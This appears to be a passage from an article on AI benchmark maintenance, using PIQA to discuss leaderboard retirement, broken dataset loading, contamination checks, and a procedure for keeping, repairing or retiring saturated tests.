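The new version lasted less than a year. In February 2025, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct MATH answers over their formatting. The average score on those problems rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. In March, burtenshaw posted on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was retired and recommended several community-run ones, but gave no reason for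 the closure. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

A benchmark can stay in use after a leaderboard drops it. Google still reported HellaSwag and WinoGrande scores for Gemma 3 in 2025. Hugging Face kept the old leaderboard results in an archive, so anyone can compare the models of 2023 with each other.

### When the software stops working

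A benchmark can also fall out of use because its files no longer load. Many evaluation tools fetched PIQA from Hugging Face through a loading script, a small program stored with the data. Version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's *datasets* library removed support for such scripts, so PIQA stopped loading.

This affected Inspect Evals, a collection of tests founded in 2024 with contributions from the UK AI Security Institute. Its PIQA page carried a warning that the change "prevents use" and instructions to install an older version of the library. Pinning an old version works for a while, but the tool then misses later fixes and may conflict with software that needs the newer library.

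The collection no longer has the pin. A later copy of the PIQA page, with a changelog entry from February 2026, has no warning. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November, requires version 4.8.5 or newer of the library, according to its listing. Those versions can't run the old script, so PIQA can run there only from a copy in another format.

Other toolkits use different copies of PIQA. Hugging Face's *Evaluation datasets* page records that one copy was converted to Parquet, a table format that needs no script. That copy has about 21,000 rows, which matches the full dataset. EvalScope uses another copy. In *When I use lm_eval and datasets to evaluate LLM, I met error*, a forum user reports that a third copy loaded when the original failed, but that the evaluation program accepted only the original's name.

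Having several copies of PIQA keeps it available but can make scores harder to compare. If someone corrects labels in one copy, different toolkits may test models on different versions. A published checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would let evaluators confirm that they have the same items.

The hidden test labels are a bigger loss. TensorFlow's catalogue lists a page on the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) leaderboard site as PIQA's homepage. Ai2 announced that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025, keeping past results visible but accepting no new submissions. Researchers therefore can't use that site to compare a new model's scores on public and hidden items, which would have been one of the better checks for contamination.

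### A procedure for keeping, repairing, restricting or retiring a test

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to set conditions for revising or retiring a test when they design it, and to act on those conditions once the best models become statistically indistinguishable. The right response to tied scores also depends on why the models are tied and what the test is for, so the following procedure takes both into account.

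1. Name the decision that the score will inform, such as ranking the best models, choosing training text or checking a compressed model.
2. Run the relevant models on the same items with the same scoring method, and make a paired comparison. If the test separates them, go to step 4.
3. Have people check the items that the models miss. If most labels are sound, keep the test, because better models may still pull apart. If most are faulty, correct or delete those items and repeat step 2.
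4. Run an options-only test, and compare scores on published items with scores on fresh ones of equal difficulty. If either check finds a serious problem, repair the items or make a narrower claim about what the score means.
5. If the test still doesn't serve the purpose in step 1, restrict it to purposes that it does serve and publish those limits with it. Retire it if there are none.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, shows why step 3 comes before any conclusion about ability. Akhtar and colleagues recount that OpenAI found many of the tasks models failed most often had faulty checks that rejected working programs. When scores plateau because of such faults, the models have less room to improve than their scores suggest.

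Esposito and Zhang recommend that a benchmark's owners keep its current items in a protected pool, keep refreshing that pool, and publish the procedures for writing and scoring items. They argue that items become less useful for measurement once published, and that open procedures make the results easier to trust. This arrangement suits a new benchmark, but it can't protect PIQA's development items, which are already public.

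Epoch AI recommends that replacement benchmarks give up at least one of four features of the classic reasoning test: it uses only text, takes people a few hours at most, is easy to mark, and covers tasks that human experts do better than models. In one example, which comes close to PIQA's subject, staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. In May 2026 the best models got about 40% right, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Answers are as easy to mark as PIQA's, but the model has to interpret images of real objects.

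Epoch AI also argues that reasoning tests are useful alongside complete, practical tasks. When a model fails a long task, the failure alone doesn't show why, but a narrower test can show whether poor reasoning contributed.

### The case for keeping a solved test

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because if the best models reach the ceiling of a valid benchmark, those models have learned to do the task. Developers can still use such a benchmark as a regression check, running it after they change a model to see whether it has lost the ability.

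Such losses appeared on Hugging Face's new leaderboard, where the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 4.9 on GPQA after rescaling, compared with 19.7 for the base model. Hugging Face wondered whether the extensive tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge, and noticed that some other chat models had become worse at mathematics.

A high starting score makes a loss from compression easier to detect, because few items are likely to change by chance. Suppose a model scores 96% on PIQA's development items, and a compressed version gets 40 of its right answers wrong and 10 of its wrong answers right. The score falls by only 1.6 points, but that is about four times the paired standard error of 0.4 points, so the loss is clearly real. On a harder test, where the model is unsure of many answers, more items would flip in both directions and could hide a loss of the same size.

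Researchers already use PIQA in much this way to test compression, although with models further from the ceiling. Wizwand's tracker page *Physical Reasoning on PIQA* lists a score of 79.7% from May 2026 for a model stored at 16 bits per parameter, and 78.0% and 76.9% for what appear to be two 2-bit versions of it. By Wang's rule of thumb, scores near 80% must differ by about 1.8 points for the difference to be significant, so the first loss (1.7 points) is borderline and the second (2.8 points) is significant. Comparing the results item by item would probably give a clearer answer, since versions of one model should make many of the same mistakes.

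When PIQA is used as a regression check, a fall in the score is more informative than a stable score. Compression could make a model worse at handling unusual situations without changing its answers to familiar PIQA items, especially if the model had memorised them. The check also needs the same prompt, scoring method and software before and after the change. The leaderboard's MATH scores rose by almost five points when only the answer-checking software had changed.

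### Applying the procedure to PIQA

Step 2 gives an unclear result when PIQA is used to rank the strongest models. In Baidu's results, the top model's lead is borderline and the next two models are tied, while the five models in Tencent's results all score around 84%. Much of the difference between the two sets of results probably comes from the scoring method, so evaluators should first run the same models with both cloze and generation scoring.

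Step 3 would take little time. A model that scores 96% misses about 74 items, which one person could review in about six hours at five minutes each. The reviewers should pool the mistakes of several models, because correcting only the labels that one model disagrees with would favour that model. They should also check a random sample of the other items, since models sometimes match a wrong label.

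The result would determine how much room PIQA has left to measure improvement. If all 74 labels are correct, a better model could still gain four points. If half are wrong, correcting them would raise this model's score to about 98% and leave a better model only two points to gain. If all are wrong, this model already answers every correctly labeled item correctly, and editing PIQA will not separate it from a better model.

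Correcting the labels would not fix the problem found in step 4. Gemma 3 12B kept about three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy when it couldn't see the goals, so a PIQA score is better evidence that a model recognises workable instructions than that it can match them to a goal. Testing for that second ability would require new items in which each solution suits a different goal. These items would amount to a new benchmark, and its creators could keep the answers private from the start.

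On this evidence, developers should stop using PIQA to rank the strongest models, without waiting for a review of its labels. It is still useful for testing small base models and as a regression check. Developers choosing training text should use it only alongside other tests, since ARC-Easy scores identified the better corpus far more often in the experiments by Heineman and colleagues. For any of these uses, evaluators should publish the scoring method, the number of items and the checksum of the copy they used. They should also publish each model's answer to every item so that others can make paired comparisons.
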